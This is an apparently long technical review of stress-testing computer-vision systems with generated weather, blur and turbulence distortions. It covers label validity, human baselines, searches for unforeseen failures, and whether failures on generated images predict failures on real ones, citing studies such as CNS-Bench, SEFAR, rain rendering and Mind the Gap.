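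Automatic checks are still used because human judgement is slow. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), one common check is how similar a new image is to its original. Similarity is a poor measure for weather, because thick fog changes nearly every pixel, yet a car in the image may still be obvious.

### Why searches find broken images

Suppose a share q of a generator's images are broken, meaning that the original label no longer holds. The classifier's answer differs from that label on a share b of the broken images and a share e of the sound ones. Among all apparent failures, the share that are broken is

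q·b / ( q·b + (1 − q)·e ).

Suppose 1% of the images are broken and the classifier gets 90% of those wrong (b = 90%). If it also gets 10% of sound images wrong, about 8% of its apparent failures are broken images. If it gets 1% of sound images wrong, the share is 48%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. Apparent failures are therefore harder to trust without checking when the classifier is more accurate. Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier human study, which found that failures were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was of high quality.

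Distortions sometimes erase the labelled object even with random sampling, and searching for high loss makes this worse. On a hard image in which the car is still visible, a classifier might give the car a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.2. If the car has vanished, the probability might fall to 1%, for a loss of 4.6. A search that only maximises the loss will select the second image. Stopping as soon as the classifier's answer changes, as *VENOM* does, removes part of this bias.

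Testers can also keep the search closer to ordinary images. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's estimate of how likely an image is to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, although the same VAE decided which tests were valid.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports human judgements of a similar remedy called truncation, which pulls each latent code towards the average code. The parameter ψ is the share of the original distance that remains. Two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST tests (44%) without truncation (ψ = 1) and 80% at ψ = 0.6. The exact rates are uncertain with so few assessors and images, but the improvement is large. However, truncation also excludes unusual but valid images, which may include the rare conditions that a stress test is supposed to find.

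### When the answer is no longer in the image

Fog can erase an object from the image file. If a car differs from the road by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, fog with β = 0.02 per metre shrinks that difference at 150 metres to about 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. At 300 metres the difference is about a fifth of one step, so most of the car's pixels are stored with the same value as the road around them, and no detector can reliably find the car.

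Blur removes information in a similar way, by reducing the contrast of fine detail until camera noise drowns it. How well could the best possible system do? An ideal observer is a calculation that uses all the information in the image in the best way. Suppose a character on a number plate is either a 3 or an 8, with equal chances, and the observer knows exactly how both would look after the blur. If d is the l2 distance between the two blurred images and the camera adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel, the highest possible accuracy is

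Φ( d / 2σ ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability.

Suppose the two clean images are a distance of 3 apart, σ is 0.05, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the blur leaves 6% of the difference, d is 0.18 and the best possible accuracy is 96%, so a plate reader that scores 60% has a serious weakness. If the blur leaves 1%, d is 0.03 and the best possible accuracy is 62%, so the same score shows almost no weakness.

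In real turbulence, the observer wouldn't know the exact blur, so the true limit is lower than this formula gives. The calculation also needs a complete list of possible scenes, which is feasible for two characters but not for every car, road and background that a detector may be used on.

### People as the baseline

For ordinary scenes, the practical way to check whether the label is still right is to ask people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) ties reliability requirements for machine vision to human performance. By that standard, a missed car counts as the detector's error if people who see only the distorted image can find it, but not if they miss it too.

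A distorted image that people can't label may still contain enough information to identify the correct label, because people don't use all the information in an image. A detector may pick up faint patterns that they overlook. When people agree on the label, that is therefore good evidence that a detector's failure is real, while their failure to label the image only suggests that the distortion has removed the necessary information.

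A comparison between people and networks has to cover the whole range of distortion. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measures robustness over a continuous range of visual change instead of at a few fixed severities. It finds a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work did, especially for blur, and warns that covering too little of the range can bias the result. So heavy blur can make a task impossible, but that doesn't explain most of the errors networks make on blurred images. The paper also finds that some groups of corruptions affect people in similar ways, so researchers can measure human performance on fewer of them.

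For the hot road, a tester could show people the generated frames without the clean originals and ask whether each contains a car, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. Some frames should contain no car, to reveal guessing, and some should be real footage or undistorted pictures, to measure how often people err without generated distortion. If the system will work on video, people should see video, since movement can reveal a car that no single frame shows clearly.

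Frames in which nobody can find the car don't count as detector errors, but they are still useful to the security firm. They show the distance and heat at which the camera is no longer good enough and a better detector won't help, though moving the camera closer might.

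## Do learned generators find failures that nobody listed?

A security firm that tests its camera against fog, rain and hot air may still miss cars because of a spider's web across the lens. One attraction of learned generators is that they might turn up such cases. Whether they can depends on what we mean by a failure that nobody anticipated. There are three possibilities:

1. The distortion is new to the tester, because it isn't on the tester's list.
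2. It is new to the vision model, because the model's training images contained nothing like it.
3. It is new to the generator, because the generator's training images contained nothing like it.

A distortion can be new in one of these ways and familiar in the others. For example, dust storms may be new to a Mars rover's vision system even though the tester listed them and the generator producing them was trained on thousands from Earth.

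### The argument that a generator only repeats its data

Sceptics can argue that a generator learns to reproduce the distortions in its training images, and that somebody chose those images, often by going out to film fog or snow. The generator can then make new pictures of fog and snow, but it cannot produce a spider's web.

The training goal supports this argument. Robey and colleagues aim for a generator that matches its training collection perfectly. Such a generator would produce only the kinds of image that the collection's source could supply. Any other kind of distortion would be a training error, so better training makes such distortions rarer.

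The argument is weaker for large diffusion models, which learn from huge collections of web images that nobody has looked through. Such a model may well be able to draw a spider's web on a lens, but a tester who hasn't thought of that distortion has no reason to ask for it.

A defender of generators can also reply that testers may expect a kind of distortion without knowing which instances of it will cause failures. A tester who lists "fog" still doesn't know what thickness of fog, or what combination of fog and rain, will hide a car from the vision system.

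### Expected weather, unexpected instances

Attacks that use no learned generator can find failures that random distortions miss. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces fog and snow programs whose settings an attack can search with gradients. The fog attack adjusts a standard method for generating cloud textures, and the snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes. Random fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, while the searched versions caused confident errors. The searched snow did more damage than the random snow even though it was lighter.

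Snow was on the list from the start, but nobody would have picked that particular snow by hand. An ordinary program produced it, rather than a learned generator. The result therefore supports searching within each kind of distortion, but it doesn't settle whether a learned generator should produce the distortions.

Kang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how models cope with attacks that are new to them. They trained 48 models on a hundred ImageNet classes and gave each model a score for each attack,

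score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack),

where both sums cover six strengths of the attack. They then averaged the scores over six attacks that use fog, snow, warping, JPEG compression, striped noise and l1-bounded changes. When they raised the limit in l∞ training from 4 to 16 (out of 255), the score against l∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. The best l2-trained model averaged 50.7, and a model with standard training 14.0. These attacks were unforeseen only for the models, since the researchers had chosen all six themselves.

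### How new is a new distortion?

A corruption with a new name can still resemble images the vision model was trained on. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on simple image edits that did not include motion blur. Those trained on overlaid, shifted copies of each image still did much better on motion blur, which such copies resemble.

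To measure resemblance, they describe an edit t by the average change it makes to a classifier's internal features:

f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ],

where h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x. The distance from a set of training edits to a test corruption is then

d = min ‖f(a) − E f(c)‖ over the sampled edits a,

where E averages over random versions c of the corruption. The formula uses the closest edit because a classifier needs very few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was noise.

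They trained a classifier on each of the 512 subsets of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 common corruptions, the rank correlation between a classifier's error and the distance from its training edits to the corruption was above 0.6, so classifiers did better on corruptions that resembled their training edits. They also built a new test set from 30 candidate corruptions, choosing the ten least like those in ImageNet-C while matching its average difficulty for a classifier with standard training. The table gives error in per cent.

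| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but fell behind AutoAugment on the new corruptions. Its advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. The advantage from combining DeepAugment and AugMix fell from 17.1 points to 9.4, so the benefit of broad training partly carries over to new corruptions.

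These classifiers date from 2021, but *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls data augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness. The finding also qualifies Wong and Kolter's gains on three held-out corruptions, since each came from a family (blur, weather or digital) that their generator had trained on.

A tester could use the same distance to check a generator, by comparing each generated distortion with the nearest one in the generator's training data. A small distance would mean that the generator is repeating something from that data. A large one could mean either a new condition or a broken image, and the tester would need other evidence to tell which.

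### Turning up the snow

Intermediate severities are the easiest unlisted cases to generate. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion to vary 14 changes in image conditions continuously. Six are kinds of weather or bad air, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons and paintings. For each change and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that moves images of that class towards, for example, heavy snow. The weights of the diffusion model become

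θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

and the tester raises s to get more snow. The adapter is active only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, which mostly preserves the layout of the scene. Each adapter takes one to two hours to train, so all 1,400 need roughly 1,400 to 2,800 hours on one graphics card.

If s is too large, the object may no longer be recognisable. Four automatic checks compare each image with a text description or with the unaltered image, and the benchmark leaves out any image that fails at least two. On hand-labelled images, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and 12% of those that still did. In a user study, about 1% of the images left in the benchmark did not show the right class. The benchmark contains 192,168 images at six values of s.

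Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. For each image, they recorded the failure point, the lowest s at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 93 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 92 | 88 | 84 | 77 |
| DeiT3, huge | 92 | 89 | 86 | 81 |
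| ResNet-50 | 91 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 81 |

CLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images, starts five points behind the tiny ConvNeXt and ends four points ahead. This comparison may favor CLIP, because the filter uses CLIP and tends to remove images in which CLIP no longer finds the object. DeiT3 also overtakes the base ConvNeXt, by two points, and the filter uses neither model. Rankings change more for individual conditions. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer beats the other architectures at low s but does worse than they do at high s.

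Testing at a single severity can therefore mislead someone choosing between models. Showing this doesn't require a learned generator, since Dünkel and colleagues also found that model rankings changed across seven levels of the programmed contrast corruption from ImageNet-C. The generator is more useful for snow that settles on and around an object, which is hard to program.

The researchers chose all 14 conditions, mostly following two earlier benchmarks, so none was new to them. Zarei and colleagues likewise started their search for rare failures from prompts for particular weather and lighting.

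A comparison with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs sorted by condition, suggests that such a list can leave out difficulties found in real photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier was more accurate on generated bad weather than on OOD-CV's real bad weather, even at high s. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality. They consider this a flaw in OOD-CV because it makes the effect of weather hard to separate from other effects. But those extra difficulties are useful to a tester looking for unlisted failures.

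### Letting the system name the feature

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, try to find features that the tester did not name. The tester supplies a rule, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane, and a tree of features that should make no difference to the rule. One branch is the colour of the vehicle ahead, with black, green and blue listed and a slot left open for anything else. The method then works in rounds:

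1. A diffusion model edits one feature in 100 images, ten times each.
2. The vision system runs on the 1,000 edited images.
3. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, describes how each failing image differs from its original.
4. A program groups similar descriptions, and the most common ones become the features to edit in the next round.

The last step matters because a change can be common among failures without causing many of them. In one analysis, blue appeared in 69% of the image pairs. But when the editor changed vehicles to blue, the driving network broke the rule in 11.3% of tests, compared with 39.7% when it changed them to green.

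The open slot produced "teal", a modest discovery because teal was not on the list but lies between two colours that were. The background branch did better, identifying lighting and traffic-light poles as causes of failure. The editor's instructions were only to change the background, but some of its edits happened to alter these details too. So the method finds unlisted features partly because the tester doesn't fully control the edits.

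Do combinations reveal failures that single changes miss? On a rule against steering left out of the leftmost lane, changed lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests and changed poles in 26.7%. If the two acted independently, changing both should cause failures in

1 − (0.709 × 0.733) ≈ 48%

of tests. The observed rate was 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the weakness, but most of this increase is what two separate causes would produce anyway. Green trucks caused fewer failures (25.5%) than green vehicles in general.

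Unlike teal, dust storms on Mars were on the tester's list, but the available Mars images contained none. Dust storms made the vision system miss large rocks in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The editor had presumably learned about dust storms from pictures taken on Earth, so this failure was probably new only to the vision system.

Overall, 93.4% of the edited images still met the rule's starting condition according to automatic checks, and 16.3% of tests failed. If every image that missed the condition also counted as a failure, those images would make up about 40% of all failures. The true share is probably lower, because Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples from the lowest-scoring group and found that the checks had rejected good images. The failure rate may also be too high because they dropped several branches in which the first round found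 no failures.

The network failed about 90% of tests of the leftmost-lane rule after general background edits. It had been trained to drive on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, so it may have failed because the edited scenes no longer looked like CARLA. Background edits caused no failures under four other driving rules, which suggests that editing alone doesn't always cause failures. A better check would be to have the editor redraw each scene without changing any feature, but the paper reports no such control. It also tests only one model per task, so it can't show whether these failures would change a ranking of models.

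### Discovery or artefact

When a generator produces something unlike its training images, the result may be a real condition that nobody photographed or a mistake. Even an intermediate severity can be wrong. Suppose a generator was trained only on images of clear air and thick fog with β = 0.02 per metre, and makes "half fog" by averaging the two pictures. A car at 50 metres then keeps (1 + 0.37)/2 ≈ 68% of its contrast, which matches a fog with β = 0.0076. A car at 150 metres keeps about 52%, which matches β = 0.0043. No uniform fog could produce both contrasts, although fog that is thicker near the camera could.

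When a tester chains two generators, as Robey and colleagues do, the order can matter because the distortions have to follow the path of the light to the camera. Fog hangs in the air while raindrops sit on the lens, so the fog generator has to run first. If it ran second, it would draw fog over the drops as if they were out on the road.

The training data doesn't constrain the generator beyond the most severe examples, so images extrapolated past that point need the most checking. A failure that appears with only one random seed may depend on an accidental detail. The simulated condition is a more likely cause if the failure recurs across many seeds and photographs, but the generator could still be making the same error every time.

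The best check is to reproduce the condition without the generator. For the teal car, a tester could set the paint colour in CARLA and run the driving network again. If the network still accelerates towards the car, the failure is a discovery, even though the generator found it by accident. If the network brakes, something else in the edited picture caused the failure. Because CARLA can set paint colour directly, a search over colours in the simulator might also have found the failure without a diffusion model.

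### A fair comparison

Finding a real failure doesn't show that a generator was the best way to find it. A fair comparison would test the same vision model on the same photographs with four methods:

- random samples from a learned generator
- a fixed list of corruptions
- a search over the settings of a physical simulator
- a search over the generator's latent codes.

Each method would get the same number of model queries, say 10,000, and its score would be the number of distinct valid failures it finds. If each photograph is tested with all 75 ImageNet-C distortions, that budget covers about 133 photographs.

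Random sampling is harder to beat than it may seem. If a type of failure turns up in a share p of random samples, N samples find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 10,000 random samples, finding at least one failure of a given type is almost certain if each sample has a probability p of one in a thousand of triggering it, but only about 10% likely if p is one in 100,000. A search that uses m queries per attempt can make only N/m attempts. To beat random sampling on that type of failure, each attempt must succeed with a probability above 1 − (1 − p)^m, or roughly m·p when p is small. A 20-step search must therefore be about 20 times as likely to succeed as a single random sample.

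The counting rules matter as much as the budget. A latent search can return hundreds of near-copies of one green car, so the testers need a rule for grouping failures before they see any results. Grouping by latent code would favour the generator, and the feature distance of Mintun and colleagues would be more neutral. People who don't know which method made an image should judge whether it is valid. Someone should also list the expected failures in advance, so that the testers can count the unlisted ones separately. The testers should also report total computing time, because gradient calculations take more than ordinary queries and training a generator takes much more.

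None of the tests in this section makes this comparison. Dünkel and colleagues run no search, Mozumder and colleagues include no baseline with an equal budget, and Kang and colleagues use no learned generator. Maryam and colleagues came closer. They ran the same search with three kinds of generator and had people check the results, but they included neither a physical simulator nor a fixed list. Fog would be a good place to start, because a formula, a corruption benchmark and several learned generators already exist for it.

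## Do failures on generated images predict failures on real ones?

A failure on a generated image matters to the security firm only if real air will cause a similar one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated tests can create false confidence by missing failures that happen in reality, or raise false alarms by reporting failures that don't. Of the 235 studies it reviews, 76% tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. The paper warns that reducing this difference doesn't by itself make simulated and physical tests give the same result.

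Tests on generated distortions could predict three things about real failures: the conditions that cause them, such as the Cn² at which a detector starts to miss cars; how detectors rank under real turbulence; and which individual photographs a detector will fail on. A test that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a detector misses the car in 200 of 1,000 photographs under generated turbulence, and in 200 of the same photographs under real turbulence. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but if the two sets of failures are unrelated, only about 40 photographs will be in both. About four out of five failures under generated turbulence will then not occur under real turbulence.

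The share of photographs on which the two tests agree can hide this. In the example, they agree on 40 failures and 640 successes, or 68% of the photographs, purely by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected if the failures are unrelated. Here κ is 0. If the tests shared 150 failures, they would agree on 90% of the photographs and κ would be about 0.69.

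A vision system's average scores on generated and real images can match even when the simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator that blurs too much and shifts pixels too little might hide small cars that the real camera would show, but leave intact outlines that real air would distort. These two errors could cancel in the average. A tester can also adjust the strength of a distortion until the averages match, and a match obtained that way is not evidence that the distortion is accurate.

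### Three kinds of artificial rain

Rain offers the most direct comparison of physics-based and learned generators, because *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) generates images of rain in three ways and also tests vision systems on real rain.

Their physical method treats distant drops as a kind of fog. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

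t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d),

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance, apparently in kilometres. At 100 mm/hr, a car keeps about 71% of its contrast at 50 metres and 36% at 150 metres. A particle simulator then works out where the larger drops fall during the exposure. For each drop, the program takes a matching streak from an existing database, bends it to fit the drop's path, and sets its brightness from an estimate of the surrounding light.

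This method leaves out wet roads, reflections and dark skies. The second method, a CycleGAN, learned these effects from 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy photographs in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. It offers no control over the amount of rain, and it sometimes invents reflections, such as one of a pole that isn't there. The third method applies the CycleGAN first and then adds the physics-based fog and streaks.

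Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, GAN rain 0.68, GAN and physical rain combined 0.52, and physical rain alone 0.44. In a follow-up with 52 of the same people, GAN rain did well on wetness but poorly on falling rain, and physical rain did the opposite.

On real nuScenes photographs, rain halved the mean average precision of the detector YOLOv2, from 32.53% in clear weather to 16.30%. (The paper also gives 24.70% and 11.09% for this comparison, a slightly larger relative loss.) Rain raised the error of Monodepth2, a network that estimates distances from a single photograph, by only 19%, from 2.96% to 3.53%.

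At 200 mm/hr, the heaviest setting, physical rain reduced YOLOv2's score from 34.6% to 20.4%, a smaller relative loss than in the real rain, but it about tripled the depth error. Tremblay and colleagues observe that the depth error grows roughly in proportion to the rainfall, so the 19% increase in the real rain corresponds to about 20 mm/hr. Matching the detection loss would take more than 200 mm/hr, so no single rainfall rate reproduces both effects.

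The likely reason is that the physical method simulates falling streaks, which the rainy photographs in nuScenes don't show. Those photographs are dark and have out-of-focus drops on the lens. Simulating streaks accurately can't predict failures that lens drops cause. The GAN was trained on images with such drops, but it learned to blur the whole picture instead of drawing them. But its rain, like the real rain, had only a slight effect on depth estimation.

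Some of the mismatch may come from the photographs. The comparison on real photographs uses 1,000 clear images and 609 rainy ones, and the rainy ones come from only 15 scenes. No scene appears in both sets, so the experiment can't show whether a network fails on the same images in artificial and real rain. It also can't show whether artificial rain ranks networks correctly, since only one network per task was tested on real rain. Artificial rain did change the rankings of segmentation networks, with ESPNet among the best three of six in clear weather but last at 200 mm/hr.

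**Training on artificial rain.** Tremblay and colleagues then trained the networks further on 1,000 images with artificial rain, starting with light rain and increasing it to 100 mm/hr. The table shows results on real photographs. For segmentation, they used PSPNet and had only 25 labelled images in each kind of weather.

| Further training | Detection, clear / rain (%) | Segmentation, clear / rain (%) | Depth error, clear / rain (%) |
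|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.53 / 16.30 | 40.8 / 18.7 | 2.96 / 3.53 |
| Physical rain | 33.51 / 19.68 | 39.0 / 25.6 | 3.15 / 3.54 |
| GAN rain | 32.26 / 18.07 | – | 2.89 / 3.40 |
| GAN and physical rain | 30.59 / 19.73 | – | 3.01 / 3.29 |

The GAN rain looked most realistic to people but helped detection least. Physical rain, alone or combined with the GAN, recovered about 3.4 of the 16.2 points that the detector had lost in real rain. For depth, only the two versions with a GAN helped, and the better one reduced the error by about 7% (the paper gives 8.2%). Leaving the networks unchanged and removing the rain from the photographs first gave the lowest depth error in rain, 3.09%, but helped detection less than physical rain did.

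The same training seemed far more successful on artificial rain. On physical rain at 200 mm/hr, the detector's score rose from 20.4% to 31.0%, close to its clear-weather level. On the combination at 100 mm/hr, it rose from 7.5% to 21.7%. These gains are three to four times those on real rain. A firm that tested only on artificial rain would have wrongly concluded that its rain problem was largely solved.

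Better performance on real rain after training is weak evidence that the artificial rain resembles it. Training with physically simulated streaks improved detection even in photographs that contain no streaks. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to rely on features that rain doesn't disturb, and many other distortions might have the same effect. They report no comparison with further training on the same 1,000 images without rain, so some of the gain may come from the extra images. For the same reason, Irshad and colleagues' gain in accuracy on real worn signs is weak evidence that failures on generated images predict failures on real ones.

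### Turbulence in thermal images

Two studies train object detectors to cope with turbulence in thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. All the turbulent images they use for training and testing are simulated. In *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models*, Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz (2022) write that they know of no public thermal dataset with turbulence, and that recording the same scene with and without it is difficult and expensive.

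Uzun and colleagues simulated air turbulence with a simple program that blurs images and shifts their pixels, smoothing the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. A setting, γ, controls the size of the shifts. They applied the program to street scenes from FLIR ADAS v2, a set of 9,711 thermal images, and trained three detectors to find cars and people. At γ = 150, the strongest setting, training on turbulent images raised the average precision of one detector, VfNet, from 23.0% to 38.9%. On test images without turbulence, its average precision also rose, from 52.4% to 54.7%. Because the same program produced the training and test distortions, these results don't show how the detectors would perform in real turbulence.

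The shifts are also much too large. By Uzun and colleagues' conversion, γ = 100 moves a point 100 metres away by an average of 0.92 metres. The tilt formula used earlier for the desert road gives about 1 millimetre, even with Cn² at 10⁻¹³, the top of its usual range. One pixel of this wide-angle camera covers about 13 centimetres at that distance, so real turbulence would be practically invisible. The theory therefore doesn't support Uzun and colleagues' belief that their settings span a realistic range.

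*How to Augment for Atmospheric Turbulence Effects* (Uzun and Akagündüz, 2024) tested three newer detectors on turbulence generated by the simple program, a Zernike-based simulator and the phase-to-space transform. The table shows average precision (%), averaged over the three detectors.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With turbulent images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turbulence | 57.0 | 58.1 | 1.2 |
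| Simple program | 40.3 | 46.5 | 6.2 |
| Zernike-based | 34.8 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
| Phase-to-space | 19.9 | 22.9 | 3.0 |

The benefit of training on simple simulated turbulence carries over to images from the other simulators, though it shrinks. It might shrink because the distortion is of a different kind or just because it is stronger, since the phase-to-space images were the hardest. The study doesn't compare simple turbulence with Zernike-based turbulence as training material. Its abstract mentions turbulent training sets from all three simulators, but the experiment as described used training images from the simple one only.

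All three simulators put the detectors in the same order: YOLOv8, RTMDet, DINO. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the order was the same without turbulence and three detectors have only six possible orders.

The printed settings make it hard to relate the scores to real conditions. For the Zernike-based images, a Cn² of 10⁻¹⁵, a distance of 2 km and a wavelength of 10.5 µm give a Fried parameter of about 3.7 metres. The listed aperture is 2.9 centimetres, so D/r0 is about 0.008 and turbulence should be almost invisible, yet the average score fell by 22 points. For the phase-to-space images, the Fried parameter of about 1.4 centimetres at 4 km would require a Cn² about 50 times the top of its usual range. Either the printed values aren't the ones used to make the images, or the simulators were not scaled correctly for this camera. A firm couldn't use these scores to predict the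 temperature or distance at which its own detector will start to fail.

### Newer models and everyday corruptions

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides evidence on whether these differences between distortions still matter for larger models. It tested 11 vision-language models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions from MMBench and MMMU-Pro. The 133 test settings comprised 42 programmed corruptions, each at three severities, and seven simple changes, such as turning the picture upside down.

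How bad an image looked poorly predicted how many answers a model would get wrong. On MMBench, the mildest glass blur, which disturbs fine local detail, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the most severe darkening. Enlarging images badly and warping them elastically did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points at the worst setting. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are sensitive to changes in spatial structure, possibly because their image encoders divide images into small patches.

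This matters for turbulence, which also warps fine structure. A tester who matches simulated turbulence to real footage by eye may get the shifts slightly wrong, and a small error could change many of the answers a model of this kind gives. Testers still need to check the statistics of the shifts, even with better models.

The effect of a corruption also depends on the questions the model is asked. Without any image, the nine models lost an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where they could often answer from the text. By Saxena and colleagues' overall error score, Qwen3-VL-30B was the most robust model on MMBench. InternVL3.5-14B was the most robust on MMMU-Pro but ranked seventh on MMBench. Of the 36 pairs of models, 21 (58%) ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, compared with about half expected by chance. A comparison of real and generated distortions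 must therefore use the same task for both, or a difference between tasks could be mistaken for a difference between distortions.

The main experiments contain no photographs degraded by real weather or a real fault. They show that recent models still have large weaknesses under programmed corruptions, but they do not show whether those weaknesses predict failures in the field.

### A small car and its virtual copy

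Driving experiments come closer to comparing failures one by one. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three steering networks in a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track, and repeated each test with a virtual car on a virtual copy of the track. Each network had one version trained on virtual images and another trained on real ones, so the comparison includes differences between the trained versions as well as between the tracks.

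The researchers added 19 programmed corruptions at five severities to the live camera pictures in both settings. That gave 95 conditions per network, with one lap per condition on each track. They scored a lap 0 if the car stayed on the track, a little more if it left and recovered, and between 11 and 15 if it left for good, with higher scores for leaving earlier.

| Network | Average score, virtual | Average score, physical | Conditions with the same score |
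|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 49 of 95 |
| Chauffeur | 6.9 | 8.9 | 48 of 95 |
| Epoch | 9.2 | 9.4 | 68 of 95 |

Epoch's average scores on the virtual and physical tracks differ by only 2%, but its score changed in 27 of 95 conditions. It did worse on the virtual lap in 16 of these and on the physical lap in 11, so the differences mostly cancelled out. The three networks ranked the same on both tracks, so a buyer could have used the virtual test to choose between them. However, the test would often have been wrong about which conditions cause failures.

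Across all three networks, the score was the same on both tracks in 165 of 285 conditions (58%), worse on the physical track in 76 and worse on the virtual one in 44. This measure is strict, because two cars that leave the track at different corners count as a disagreement. But under the weather corruptions, only 4 of 60 virtual laps and 7 of 60 physical laps were free of failures, so the two tracks would have agreed on most failures even if the individual results were unrelated. Virtual tests most clearly overstated reliability under changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, where 18 of 45 laps were free of failures on the virtual track and only 7 of 45 on the physical one.

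Attacks had the opposite effect. For each network, Stocco and colleagues calculated a single pattern that pushes the steering to one side when added to every frame. The physical result was better than the virtual one in 16 of 36 conditions and never worse. Chauffeur left the virtual track in 8 of its 12 attacked laps but never left the physical one. Stocco and colleagues think noise in real images makes such precise patterns less effective. If so, a learned generator's worst-case images may also cause false alarms when those images depend on fine detail that a real camera would disturb.

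Virtual tests can still help decide what to test physically. The virtual car completed its lap without a failure in 86 conditions, but the physical car failed in 25 of them. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the network had been on the virtual track and selected the conditions where its uncertainty was above the median. The 42 selected conditions contained 21 of the 25 physical failures, and the other 44 contained four. This suggests that the firm should record a detector's confidence on generated images even when it finds the car, because a low-confidence detection may be the best available warning of a real failure.

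This experiment can't show whether generated distortions are accurate. The same program corrupted the pictures on both tracks, so the distortion was equally artificial in each. The only learned generator, a CycleGAN, helped estimate the physical car's position from its camera pictures. And with one lap per condition, there is no way to tell how often two physical laps under the same corruption would have had different results.

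Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco later tried to find which part of a virtual test causes the disagreements. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), they compared fully simulated runs, real runs, and two mixtures. In one, a real car moved around a room but received simulated pictures. In the other, it received real pictures with virtual obstacles drawn into them. Differences in the pictures affected driving more than differences in how the car moved, and only the mixture with real pictures reproduced the failures of real runs. This favours adding as little as possible to real footage. For turbulence, a tester could film an empty road through hot air and insert a car, but the car would need the same distortion as the road around it, so the tester would still have to generate realistic distortion.

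### An experiment that would settle it for turbulence

A convincing test needs the same scenes with real and generated turbulence, and a measurement of how strong the real turbulence was. It could run as follows:

1. Choose several sites with long, hot paths. Train the generator on footage from some of them and keep the others out of all training and tuning.
2. At the held-out sites, put up large printed photographs of cars and empty roads, whose clean originals are known exactly. Add some parked cars, to check that prints don't behave differently.
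3. Before filming, generate 1,000 distorted versions of each photograph at several values of Cn², using the camera's real lens, exposure and distance. Record how often each of ten detectors misses the car, and publish these predictions.
4. Film each target through hot air while a scintillometer, which measures the twinkling of a light beam, records Cn² along the path. Take 100 frames several seconds apart, so that the air has time to change.
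5. Film the same targets in cool, calm air. Misses there are due to the lens, the print or the distance and not to turbulence.

Nobody can know Cn² in advance, so the predictions must cover a range of values. The tester later looks up the prediction for the value the instrument recorded. People who haven't seen the originals should also check that the cars are still visible in the real frames.

Because turbulence is random, individual generated frames can't be matched to real ones. The right comparison for a photograph is between the predicted miss rate and the observed one, for example 30% and 22%. With 100 independent frames and a true rate of 20%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so even a perfect generator would not match it exactly. Comparing two halves of the real frames would show how much disagreement chance alone produces.

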